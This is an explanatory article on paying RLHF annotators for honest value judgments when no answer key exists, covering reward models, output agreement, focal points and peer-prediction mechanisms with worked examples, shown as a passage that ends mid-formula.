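# Eliciting honest value judgments for AI training when no ground truth exists

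## What is different about training on judgments that have no answer key?

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. They pay people, known as annotators or labelers, to read a model's answers and record which is better, kinder or more harmful. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores each answer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

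For some tasks, such as arithmetic or code that comes with tests, the company can check an annotator's work. But when an annotator judges a reply to be rude, no later event will show whether the judgment was right, so the company cannot pay for accuracy. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have designed payments for such cases that depend only on what other people report. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them. Peer prediction scores a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. The Bayesian truth serum asks for an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers. Self-resolving prediction markets pay traders based on a price or forecast inside the market instead of an outside event.

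### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. For each task, a contractor read a prompt, such as a request for a short story, and ranked between four and nine answers to it. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons between two answers, so each task yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

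The reward model is itself a language model, altered at its last layer so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of choices go to A. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded choices. For one comparison it is

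loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert derives this loss step by step from the formula, which he calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". When many people judge the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds. If 90% choose A, for example, the gap is log 9, or about 2.2.

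In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term, whose weight β the developers set, keeps the model from drifting too far from the text it wrote before. No human needs to read the answers at this stage. Whatever pattern the annotators left in their choices now shapes answers to prompts they never saw. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. They depend on the same human choices.)

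This procedure does not use a correct answer. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the same course that preferences "are what we reach for when there is no right answer". The loss rises when the reward model's prediction differs from the annotator's choice, whether or not that choice was a good one. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose data had not been used in training. The models predicted about 70% of these labelers' choices, while labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI paid for only one annotator's judgment on most comparisons, so those judgments could not be compared with a second annotator's.

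### Where the incentive enters

The loss treats each recorded choice as a sample of what people prefer. But these choices are made at work, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

Effort is the simplest problem. Reading two long answers closely takes time, and a flat fee pays the same for a close reading as for a coin flip. Lehmann draws the blunt conclusion that if forming a judgment costs anything at all, and the pay does not depend on the report, a respondent who cares only about money will not bother. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, do not assume bad intentions; exhaustion and lack of expertise are enough. In their model an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons with care and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful annotator would choose A with probability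 p, the recorded probability is

η × p + (1 − η) / 2

With p at 90% and η at 60%, the recorded share for A falls to 74%, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0. Coin-flip answers narrow the gap between a reward model's scores, but with enough data they do not reverse its ranking, so A still scores higher.

Copying from a language model saves annotators as much effort as flipping a coin and is harder to spot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for this. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to write summaries. The two vendors that supplied annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*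 (2025), a public set of human comparisons, took measures to prevent such copying. It is a worse problem than coin flipping when payment depends on comparing people's reports, because two annotators who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes.

Annotators may also guess what the client wants in order to keep the work. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a labeling task. Other companies mix in test questions with known answers, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) examines bonuses for annotators who do well on them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the conditions of US data workers. Together, these conditions give workers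 good reason to guess.

Annotators do more harm by choosing what they think the client wants than by being careless. If 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one, but half of that 60% choose the flattering one because they think the client likes it, only 30% of the recorded choices favor the blunt answer. The reward model then ranks the flattering answer first. Hiring more annotators does not help, because the errors all favor the flattering answer.

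Finally, an annotator may care how the finished model behaves and lie to influence it. If a company averages ten harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, an annotator who thinks the right rating is 6 and expects the other nine to be 4 can bring the average closer to 6 by reporting 10 than by reporting 6. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this manipulation and calls a training procedure strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever data the others supply. Most of the payments that Lehmann reviews do not address this motive. His statement of the problem assumes a respondent who cares only about the reward, not about how the payer uses the information.

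### Why the usual payment for honesty needs an outcome

Forecasters can also be lazy or dishonest, but proper scoring rules offer a remedy. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters for a probability forecast so that their expected payment is highest when they report what they really believe. The best-known rule pays 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 from reporting 70%, compared with 0.75 from reporting 50% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

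Some payment rules that seem sensible lack this property. If the payer uses the plain distance between outcome and forecast instead of its square, the same person expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a proper rule, honest reporting is the best choice whatever anyone else reports, provided that the forecaster wants the highest expected pay and is indifferent to risk.

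The payment formula includes the outcome, so the payer cannot compute the payment without it. How serious this is depends on why the outcome is missing.

The answers to some questions only become known later. A manager who asks how much the firm will sell next quarter can wait three months and pay for the forecast then. Waiting fails in a few cases. In Lehmann's example, an employee who must estimate the chance that the firm will go bankrupt can expect payment only if it survives, and so has reason to answer zero.

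Other questions can be resolved, but only at considerable expense. For example, finding out whether a published experiment would replicate requires running it again. The payer does not need to check every answer, because a proper scoring rule stays proper when the payer multiplies it by a positive constant, and checking at random multiplies the expected score by the probability of a check. If the payer replicates one study in ten, chosen at random, and pays ten times the score on that one, each forecaster's expected payment is the same as if every study were replicated.

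If a question never resolves, the probability of checking an answer is zero, so no payment that depends on a check, however large, can create an incentive. Lehmann's examples include the side effects that a patient felt in a drug trial and the effects of a policy that a government rejected. Value judgments cannot be checked either. The LessWrong essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth* argues that there is no fixed set of human values to discover, because small changes of context change which value applies. For example, it may be fine to leave a party early, but not your sister's bachelorette party. Even if each situation has a right answer, as a believer in moral facts could reply, a payment cannot depend on an answer that nobody can observe.

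Companies cannot make up for the missing answer key by paying a bonus to annotators whose labels improved the finished model, because they cannot trace a good or bad result to one annotator. As Liu and colleagues explain, companies pool each person's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data, and evaluate the result much later on dozens of measures. The evaluation can also depend on judgments without an answer key. The main measure of success for InstructGPT, for example, was how often labelers preferred its answers.

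### What the annotator is asked for

An annotator asked "Is this offensive?" could answer with their own preference, their view of what is right, or their forecast of what the community thinks. For example, they may find a joke about religion funny, think that an assistant should not tell it, and expect seven in ten people to take offense. Each answer can be a sincere report, meaning a report of the judgment the person actually holds rather than a guess about which answer will earn money.

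Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear which of these they want from annotators, and shows how a question's wording affects the answer. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for a prediction about other people. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks what ought to happen. "Which best fits company policy?" asks the annotator to judge on the company's behalf.

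These differences affect which answers can be paid for accuracy. The company can settle the policy question by writing gold labels, which are answers it treats as correct. A forecast of community opinion can be checked by surveying a representative sample, which is expensive, and a proper scoring rule could then reward the forecast. A person's own preference and their view of what is right cannot be checked. A scheme presented as eliciting either one may in practice be collecting forecasts of opinion, which are easier to reward.

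*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much annotators' labels depend on what they are asked. It split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed on average 73.9% of the time. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time.

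The guidelines produced agreement by giving annotators a rule to apply, which is a partial answer key, so the 93.7% is not evidence that the second group was more honest. The third group's result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to control the request by rewording it, since these annotators seem to have kept applying their personal views. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also had trouble with wording. They first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

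### A rude reply, and the vocabulary of games

Suppose annotators must say yes or no to whether a chatbot's reply is rude. Half of the replies are curt, and 40% of people sincerely find a curt reply rude. The other half are plain, and 5% of people find a plain reply rude. The annotators know these figures but not which kind of reply they are judging, so they have only their own reaction to go on. Among replies of the same kind, knowing one person's reaction doesn't help predict another's.

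What an annotator privately perceives or judges about an item before reporting is called a signal. Here the signal is finding the reply rude or not finding it rude, and the company sees only the report. The assumption that all respondents start from the same probabilities, and differ only in their signals, is called a common prior. (The set-up also assumes that people have a definite judgment before anyone asks, which is doubtful for many questions of value.)

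Before reading a reply, everyone puts the chance that a given person will find it rude at 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If people report sincerely, this is also the prior chance of a yes. In 20% of all cases, the reply is curt and the person finds it rude. After reading it, someone who finds the reply rude should therefore conclude that it is curt with probability 20/22.5, or 89%. For that person, the chance that a sincere peer says yes is 0.89 × 40% + 0.11 × 5%, or about 36%. For someone who does not find the reply rude, the same calculation gives about 19%.

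| What the annotator knows | Chance that the reply is curt | Chance that a sincere peer says yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 22.5% |
| "I find it rude" | 89% | 36% |
| "I do not find it rude" | 39% | 19% |

An annotator's own reaction is thus evidence about other people's reactions, and peer-based payments are designed to use this link. But the link is weak. Even an annotator who finds the reply rude should think there is a 64% chance that a peer will say it isn't.

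Once one person's pay depends on another person's report, the two are playing a game in the economist's sense. A strategy is a rule for turning a signal into a report, such as reporting sincerely or always saying no. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains, in expectation, by deviating alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches sides alone will crash, and so is everyone driving on the right. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be useless to the person who set it up.

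In an uninformative equilibrium, annotators' reports do not depend on their signals (what they actually think of each reply). If the company asked two annotators whether each reply was rude and paid them whenever their answers matched, both could always say no and always be paid. An annotator who correctly called a reply rude would lose the payment, and the company would learn nothing about rudeness from their answers. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore shows only that an annotator who expects the others to be honest gains nothing by lying.

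## Why does paying people to agree yield guesses about others?

Output agreement is the simplest payment scheme that needs no answer key. It pays a respondent whenever their report matches another respondent's. Its best-known use is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). The online game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Each types words without seeing the other's, and they score points once both have typed the same word. Players are told only to "think like each other", not to describe the image. But the image is all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match.

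The ESP game worked well. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for 293,760 images. Fifteen people who had never played then looked at 20 of the images with six labels each. They said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the images to someone who couldn't see them, and thought fewer than 2% were unrelated. Google bought a license in 2006 and, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013), ran its own version until September 2011.

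The labels were accurate but often bland. Pairs tended to agree first on very general words, such as "man" or "picture", so von Ahn and Dabbish banned the words that earlier pairs had agreed on for an image. Lehmann calls such games disguised guessing games because, for example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" if they doubt that their partner will recognize the species. "Lynx" is still a true answer, but a yes-or-no question about whether a reply is rude offers no vaguer true answer, so a respondent who expects to be outnumbered can match only by answering against their own view.

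### When a match pays better than a sincere report

Suppose that, in the earlier example about rude replies, the company pays $1 for each match and the other annotators report sincerely. An annotator who finds a reply rude expects 36 cents from saying yes and 64 cents from saying no. One who does not find it rude expects 81 cents from saying no. Both expect to earn more by saying no, and as the people who find replies rude switch, yes answers become rarer and saying no pays even more. Eventually everyone says no to everything, which is the uninformative equilibrium from that example.

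Training on these labels gives a reward model no basis for scoring curt and plain replies differently. The annotators have no reason to complain, because every report now matches, whereas sincere reports would have matched only 71% of the time.

Output agreement does support honesty if each respondent's own answer is also the likeliest answer of a peer. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, call signals with this property self-dominating. For every signal s and every other signal t,

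P(peer has s, given that I have s) > P(peer has t, given that I have s)

When this condition fails, they note, output agreement encourages people to over-report the majority signal. With two possible answers, the condition requires everyone, whatever their reaction, to think a peer is more than 50% likely to share it. If 90% of people found curt replies rude instead of 40%, someone who found a reply rude would expect a peer to say yes with probability 86%, and someone who did not would expect a no with probability 87%. People would then earn more by answering honestly, but these are replies they nearly agree on anyway.

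Paying for agreement can reward a false report even when one person's reaction is evidence about another's. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) points out that two-valued signals can be positively correlated without being self-dominating. In the original example, finding a reply rude raises the chance that a peer says yes from 22.5% to 36%, which is still below 50%, so answering no is more likely to match. Peer prediction fixes this by rewarding the increase. Self-dominance also fails for anyone who knows that their view is unusual. An annotator from a small religious community who knows that few colleagues share its idea of blasphemy loses money by answering honestly.

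Even when the condition holds for yes and no answers, it may not hold for the impressions behind them. People usually perceive rudeness by degree, so they need a cut-off to answer yes or no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models the impression as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part specific to each person, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the company announces that anything above 0.1 counts as rude. Someone above the cut-off thinks it 64% likely that a peer is above it too, and someone below it thinks it 69% likely that a peer is also below, so the condition seems to hold.

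If an annotator's impression is 0.11, part of that is probably personal, so the best guess about a peer's impression is only half as large, 0.055, which is below the cut-off. The chance that the peer says yes is 48%, so the annotator does better to say no. If everyone just above 0.1 does the same, the working cut-off rises to, say, 0.13, and people just above 0.13 face the same choice. The cut-off keeps rising until nobody says yes. A cut-off below zero keeps falling until everybody says yes. Only a cut-off of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and any small disturbance sets it moving. How fast this would happen among real annotators is unclear, since the difference between a 48% and a 52% chance of a match is easy to miss.

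### Why only common knowledge is safe

Waggoner and Chen (2013) found in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that if the company assumes nothing about how respondents' information is related, output agreement can collect at most common knowledge. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

Suppose that two players ignore their private information and each give the best answer based on their common knowledge. Because they use the same facts, they give the same answer and earn the full payment. A player who alone gives a different answer earns less. Answering from common knowledge is therefore an equilibrium, so paying people to agree can collect what they commonly know.

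The case of a single expert among people who know only the common prior shows why the company cannot count on more. The other people have no further information, so they report the same thing whatever the truth is. The expert's pay depends only on the reports, so a report that pays best in one situation pays best in all of them. The expert can therefore give the same answer every time without losing pay, even though the honest answer changes. The same argument applies to output agreement and any other payment formula that ignores how respondents' information is related. To guarantee that it draws out private judgments, a scheme needs an assumption about that relation, such as the self-dominating condition.

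Waggoner and Chen also proved that uninformative equilibria are very hard to avoid. If respondents ignore their signals, they are playing an ordinary game in which each picks a report and the formula sets the payments. John Nash proved in 1951 that every such game with a finite list of options has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose at random. If all respondents play that equilibrium regardless of their signals, they are also in equilibrium in the original game. Waggoner and Chen knew of no published scheme that avoided such equilibria.

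Players who start out sincere but then reason about each other can end up with something worse than common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example that also works with rude replies. Alice and Bob earn money when their answers match. They both know that 40% of replies are harmless, 35% contain an insult that Bob misses, and 25% contain an insult that he catches. Alice catches every insult but can't tell which ones Bob catches.

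Bob starts by reporting what he believes. When he notices no insult, the chance that the reply is harmless is 40/75, or 53%, so he says "harmless". When Alice sees an insult, the chance that Bob has missed it is 35/60, or 58%, so she says "harmless" too. She now says "harmless" every time, so Bob's best response is to do the same, even when he has caught an insult. They both end up reporting "harmless" for the quarter of all replies that they both know are insulting. Their reports would have been more accurate if they had ignored the replies and always said "rude", which is right 60% of the time.

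Numerical ratings work somewhat better. If the payment falls with the squared distance between two annotators' ratings, this kind of reasoning leads to the average implied by common knowledge. But if the only common knowledge is general statistics about replies, every reply gets the same average rating.

Waggoner and Chen think their result is good news for tasks such as labeling images, where most people should know the answer. They add that a company could recruit experts and collect their common knowledge. When the question is about values, a group's common knowledge is its conventional opinion, so the company learns little about how many members privately disagree.

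### Beauty contests and focal answers

Alice's reasoning about Bob resembles that of the competitors in a newspaper contest, to whom the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Each competitor picks the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the one whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A competitor who wants the prize picks the faces that others will like instead of following their own taste. But the others are doing the same, so the competitor has to guess what they will guess. Keynes called this the third degree, "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and believed that some people went on to the fourth and fifth.

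Economists now use "beauty contest" for any game that pays players for guessing what the others will choose. The players may have good judgments of their own. In Keynes's example, an investor who thinks a share is worth 30 should not pay 25 for it if the market will value it at 20 three months later.

Guessing what others will guess could go on forever. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, proposed that people stop by settling on whatever stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. He tried puzzles on small groups that he admitted were unscientific samples. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Asked where and when to meet a stranger in New York City with no prior arrangement, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Which answer is focal depends on who is playing, and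 Schelling thought his respondents may have chosen Grand Central because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

One of Schelling's puzzles closely resembles paid labeling. On the first ballot of an election, Robinson gets 29 votes, Jones 28, and three other candidates share the remaining 43. Voters on the second ballot don't care who wins, and earn a reward only if they vote for a candidate who gets a majority. Of 22 respondents, 20 voted for Robinson. Robinson's lead of one vote in 100 had become 91% of the vote, so anyone who saw only the second ballot would badly misjudge what people had wanted on the first. When Schelling changed the puzzle so that Jones and Robinson were tied, 16 of 18 respondents chose Jones, apparently because his name came first on the list.

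The focal answer doesn't have to be a good one. In another puzzle, players must pick the same letter, and Schelling imagines a sign on the wall that tells everyone to choose R when in doubt. Players will choose R because they know everyone else can see the sign, even if nobody thinks R is better than the other letters.

### How much private judgment survives

Most annotators probably want to give a good answer as well as a matching one. The economists Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out what happens when people have both motives. Their model was meant for financial markets, but it is easy to restate for ratings of rudeness. Let θ be how rude the average person would find a reply. Each annotator has a private reaction x and also sees a public signal y, such as a similar example in the guidelines. Both equal θ plus random error. The precision of a signal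 is 1 divided by the variance of its error; call it α for the public signal and β for the private one. An annotator who gives the rating a receives

payoff = −(1 − r) × (a − θ)² − r × (L − average L)

Here L is the average squared distance between this annotator's rating and everyone else's, and r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching. The best choice is

a = (1 − r) × (expected θ) + r × (expected average rating)

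In the only equilibrium, each annotator gives their private reaction the weight

β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

and gives the public signal the rest.

To derive the formula when the signals are equally precise, start with the best estimate of θ, which is halfway between x and y. Suppose the other annotators give their own reactions weight k. Their private errors cancel out, so their average rating is kθ + (1 − k)y. An annotator's best estimate of that average therefore gives x a weight of k/2. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so k = (1 − r)/2 + rk/2, which gives k = (1 − r)/(2 − r). The table shows the result for an annotator whose own reaction is 8 out of 10 when the guidelines suggest 4.

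| Weight on matching (r) | Weight on private reaction | Rating given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 4.7 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 4.0 |

Keynes's degrees explain why the public signal outweighs the private one. This annotator's best estimate of θ is 6. Their estimate of other people's average estimate is 5, because the others have also seen the 4. One degree further it is 4.5, then 4.25, and so on toward 4. The more an annotator cares about matching, the more these later estimates affect their answer. The limiting case is output agreement among people who care only about money, where private reactions have no effect on the answers.

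This makes a company's averaged ratings less accurate, because private errors tend to cancel in an average, while the error in the public signal, which everyone shares, does not. With ten annotators and equally precise private and public signals, Morris and Shin's formulas imply that the average is most accurate when each annotator gives 91% of the weight to their own reaction. At r = 0.8 they give it 17%, and the expected squared error of the average is more than seven times as large as it could be. The model assumes that everyone is estimating a single θ. Where people's values differ, a private reaction far from the average may not be an error, and the company also loses information about the disagreement.

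In labeling, guidelines are the most obvious public signal. Convergence on them is useful if the company wants annotators to apply its policy, but not if it wants their own judgments. Earlier labels can also serve as a signal, since annotators who see approved examples, or hear why a reviewer rejected their work, learn what reviewers expect and know that their colleagues have learned it too. Annotators can also rely on stereotypes, even without any shared document. If they believe that their colleagues favor long, confident answers, output agreement pays them to choose those answers even if none of them prefers them, and the labels then seem to confirm the belief.

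### When a guess about others is the better label

Sometimes the company should ask for a guess about others. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested this with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans in the United States. Participants read short statements on topics such as abortion and gun control and rated, from 0 to 1, how far each counted as an argument under a given definition. The ratings were supposed to depend on form, but people tended to rate arguments from their own side higher. The 1,260 participants in the main experiment then estimated the average rating from a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans.

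The estimates were much less partisan than the ratings. For arguments with a Democratic slant, the two parties' median ratings differed by 0.15 and their median estimates by 0.02. For Republican arguments, the differences were 0.14 and 0.01. With fewer than 19 annotators per statement, the average of their estimates was closer to the whole group's average rating than the average of their own ratings was. When all the annotators came from one party, this held for up to about 40 annotators. Most projects use only one to five per item.

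Participants exaggerated how harshly Republicans would rate Democratic arguments, which pulled their estimates for those arguments toward 0.5 when the true average was about 0.7. Offering half of the participants in the main experiment a bonus for accurate estimates made no notable difference. The comparison also rests on only four statements, which Jakobsen and colleagues chose because a pilot study had shown partisan bias in ratings of them.

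Estimates also shrink the differences between items, which are all a reward model learns from. In the main experiment, Democratic arguments had an average rating about 0.17 higher than Republican ones, but the average estimates differed by only about 0.08. In the rude-reply example, if each annotator honestly forecasts the share of people who would say yes, the average forecast is 26% for curt replies and 19% for plain ones, when the true shares are 40% and 5%.

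Jakobsen and colleagues' participants were also guessing ratings that others had given without any reward for matching. Under output agreement, those others would have been guessing too.

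## How does peer prediction make honesty an equilibrium?

In the rude-reply example, an annotator who finds a reply rude earns more under output agreement by saying no, even though their reaction makes a peer more likely to say yes. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed how to pay annotators for that increase in likelihood. They called their method peer prediction, a name now used for all the payment methods derived from it.

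### Turning a report into a forecast

The annotator reports only yes or no. The company then picks another annotator, the reference agent, and calculates how likely someone with the reported reaction should think it is that the reference agent will say yes. This requires knowing beforehand how common each type of reply is and how often people find each type rude. In the example, the forecast is 36.11% if the annotator reports yes and 18.55% if the annotator reports no. The company scores the forecast against the reference agent's actual report with a proper scoring rule, such as 1 − (outcome − forecast)².

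| Report | Forecast of a yes | Score if the reference agent says yes | Score if the reference agent says no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.3611 | 0.5918 | 0.8696 |
| No | 0.1855 | 0.3366 | 0.9656 |

An annotator who finds the reply rude, and expects the reference agent to be sincere, puts the chance of a yes at 0.3611. Their expected scores are

saying yes: 0.3611 × 0.5918 + 0.6389 × 0.8696 = 0.769

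saying no: 0.3611 × 0.3366 + 0.6389 × 0.9656 = 0.738

Someone who does not find it rude puts the chance at 0.1855, so they expect 0.849 from saying no and 0.818 from saying yes. Both do best by answering honestly, so honesty is an equilibrium. Annotators don't need to calculate this if they trust the company to do it correctly.

When a person reports sincerely, the company turns the report into the forecast that the person believes, and a proper scoring rule rewards that forecast. The argument requires only that different reactions lead to different beliefs about the reference agent. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance, and in their model it fails only by coincidence.

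With two possible answers, the method works by moving a threshold, which is how likely a peer must be to say yes before saying yes earns more than saying no. The threshold drops from 50% under output agreement to 27.3% under the quadratic score. That is halfway between the two forecasts, so a rater whose reaction is yes forecasts a probability above the threshold, and one whose reaction is no forecasts a probability below it. The peer truth serum moves the threshold with a simpler rule. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward for a match as 1 divided by the prior probability of the matched answer. A match on yes would earn 1/0.225 = 4.44 and a match on no 1/0.775 = 1.29, which puts the threshold at 22.5%.

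Some annotators still have a reason to lie. Suppose an annotator finds a reply rude but believes that only 20% of colleagues would agree. That is below the 27.3% threshold, so the annotator expects to earn more by saying no. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive depends on the company computing a forecast that the annotator would accept. They suggest modeling groups with different tastes separately and letting people report their beliefs about others before they see the item.

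A rater's hunch about how colleagues will react to a particular item is harder to handle. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can also guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks for only one rating, the economist may shade it toward that guess. Miller and colleagues recommend asking a separate question for each perspective, so that raters have no unreported knowledge that would help predict the next report.

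### What it costs to make people read

Honest reporting also has to pay better than not reading the reply. Miller and colleagues prove that the company can always ensure this by multiplying every score by a large enough number, since that preserves the incentive for honesty. They do not say how large the number has to be for a question like this one, but we can calculate it for the example.

An annotator who doesn't read the reply does best to say no, and expects a score of 0.824 if everyone else is sincere. One who reads it and answers sincerely expects 0.225 × 0.769 + 0.775 × 0.849 = 0.831. Reading adds only 0.007 to the expected score because one person's reaction is only weak evidence of another's. If reading takes effort worth 10 cents, the company must therefore pay more than $14 per point. At that rate, the best and worst payments for a single reply differ by about $9. The company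 can subtract a fixed sum from every payment without changing the incentives, but if no payment may fall below zero, the average is still about $7 per reply.

### Equilibria that pay more than honesty

If everyone says no to everything, each no becomes a forecast of 18.55% for an event that never happens, and scores 0.966 every time, compared with an average of 0.831 under honesty. Nobody gains by deviating, because a lone yes would score 0.870. The company pays more than it would for honest answers and learns nothing, because annotators can earn these scores without reading anything.

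There are other equilibria in between. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists every equilibrium for questions with two answers and positively correlated signals. There are always between seven and nine, and in each one everybody uses the same strategy. The rude-reply example has seven. In one of them, people who find a reply rude say so only 76% of the time, and everyone else says it isn't rude. Annotators who do this earn 0.858 on average, which is more than honest annotators earn.

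Waggoner and Chen's argument, described earlier, shows that uninformative equilibria nearly always exist, but it leaves open whether they must pay well. With two respondents, two answers and one item, at least one of them must pay more than honesty, a result that Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, credit to Jurca and Faltings. When signals are positively correlated, honesty can be an equilibrium only if yes pays better than no when the peer says yes, and no pays better than yes when the peer says no. The highest payment is therefore for a match on one of the two answers. Honest people sometimes disagree and sometimes match on the other answer, so they earn less on average than people who all give the best-paid answer every time.

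Miller and colleagues suggest funding each annotator's payment from another annotator's, so that the group as a whole cannot gain from collusion. This removes the extra pay for always saying no, but honest groups then earn no more than lazy ones, even though only the honest groups do the reading.

In a label-swapping equilibrium, everyone says yes when they mean no and no when they mean yes. A reward model trained on these reports would rank the replies in reverse. Swapping is not an equilibrium in the original example. Someone who finds the reply rude would expect 64% of peers to say yes, far above the threshold, so they would say yes too instead of swapping. But if 90% of people found curt replies rude instead of 40%, swapping would be an equilibrium, with an average payment of 0.8813, compared with 0.8815 for honesty.

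Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that a company that doesn't know the prior cannot always pay honesty more than swapping. For example, 22.5% of reactions might be "rude" in one world, while in a second world the two reactions trade places, so that 77.5% are. Honest annotators in the first world send the same reports as swapping annotators in the second, so they receive the same pay. Likewise, swapping annotators in the first world receive the same pay as honest annotators in the second. If honesty paid more than swapping in both worlds, honest annotators in the first would have to earn both more and less than honest annotators in the second.

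Swapping labels takes a lot of coordination and gains nothing if honesty pays equally well. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore designed a payment scheme under which honesty earns as much as swapping, and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. The scheme does not need the prior. It asks respondents for a forecast as well as an answer, and pays each of them for agreeing with individual peers while paying the group for disagreement.

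### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

If the company does know the prior, it can do better than a tie. Kong and colleagues start by choosing the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. One of the rules they derive pays only for matches, at a different rate for each answer. With the rude-reply figures, a match on yes pays 1 and a match on no pays

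√[(0.3611 × 0.1855) / (0.6389 × 0.8145)] = 0.359

Honest annotators then earn 0.308 on average, compared with 0.300 in the best of the other informative equilibria. If reading a reply takes 10 cents' worth of effort, this rule also costs only about $1 per reply, instead of $7 under the quadratic score.

However, always saying no still earns 0.359, and always saying yes earns 1. Kong and colleagues therefore fine each annotator whenever all the other annotators give the same answer. Annotators cannot affect their own fines, so the fines do not change what they want to report, but if everyone says yes to everything, everyone pays the fine every time.

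Honest annotators will sometimes be unanimous too, so the fine works only with enough annotators to make unanimity rare. Kong and colleagues needed at most 30 respondents for one prior they describe as not very good. With the payments above, their condition requires about 75 annotators for each reply, because honest annotators so often all answer no for plain replies. OpenAI used one annotator for most of its InstructGPT comparisons. The method also works only for questions with two answers, and only when one answer is more common than the other beforehand. If both were equally common, swapped reports would look the same as honest ones.

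### Comparing agreement across tasks

With only one reply to look at, a company cannot tell whether two annotators both said no because they read it or because they always say no. With several replies, it can. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay annotators for agreeing on a shared task, minus the agreement to expect from their general habits:

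pay = (1 if the reports on the shared task match, otherwise 0) − [x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y)]

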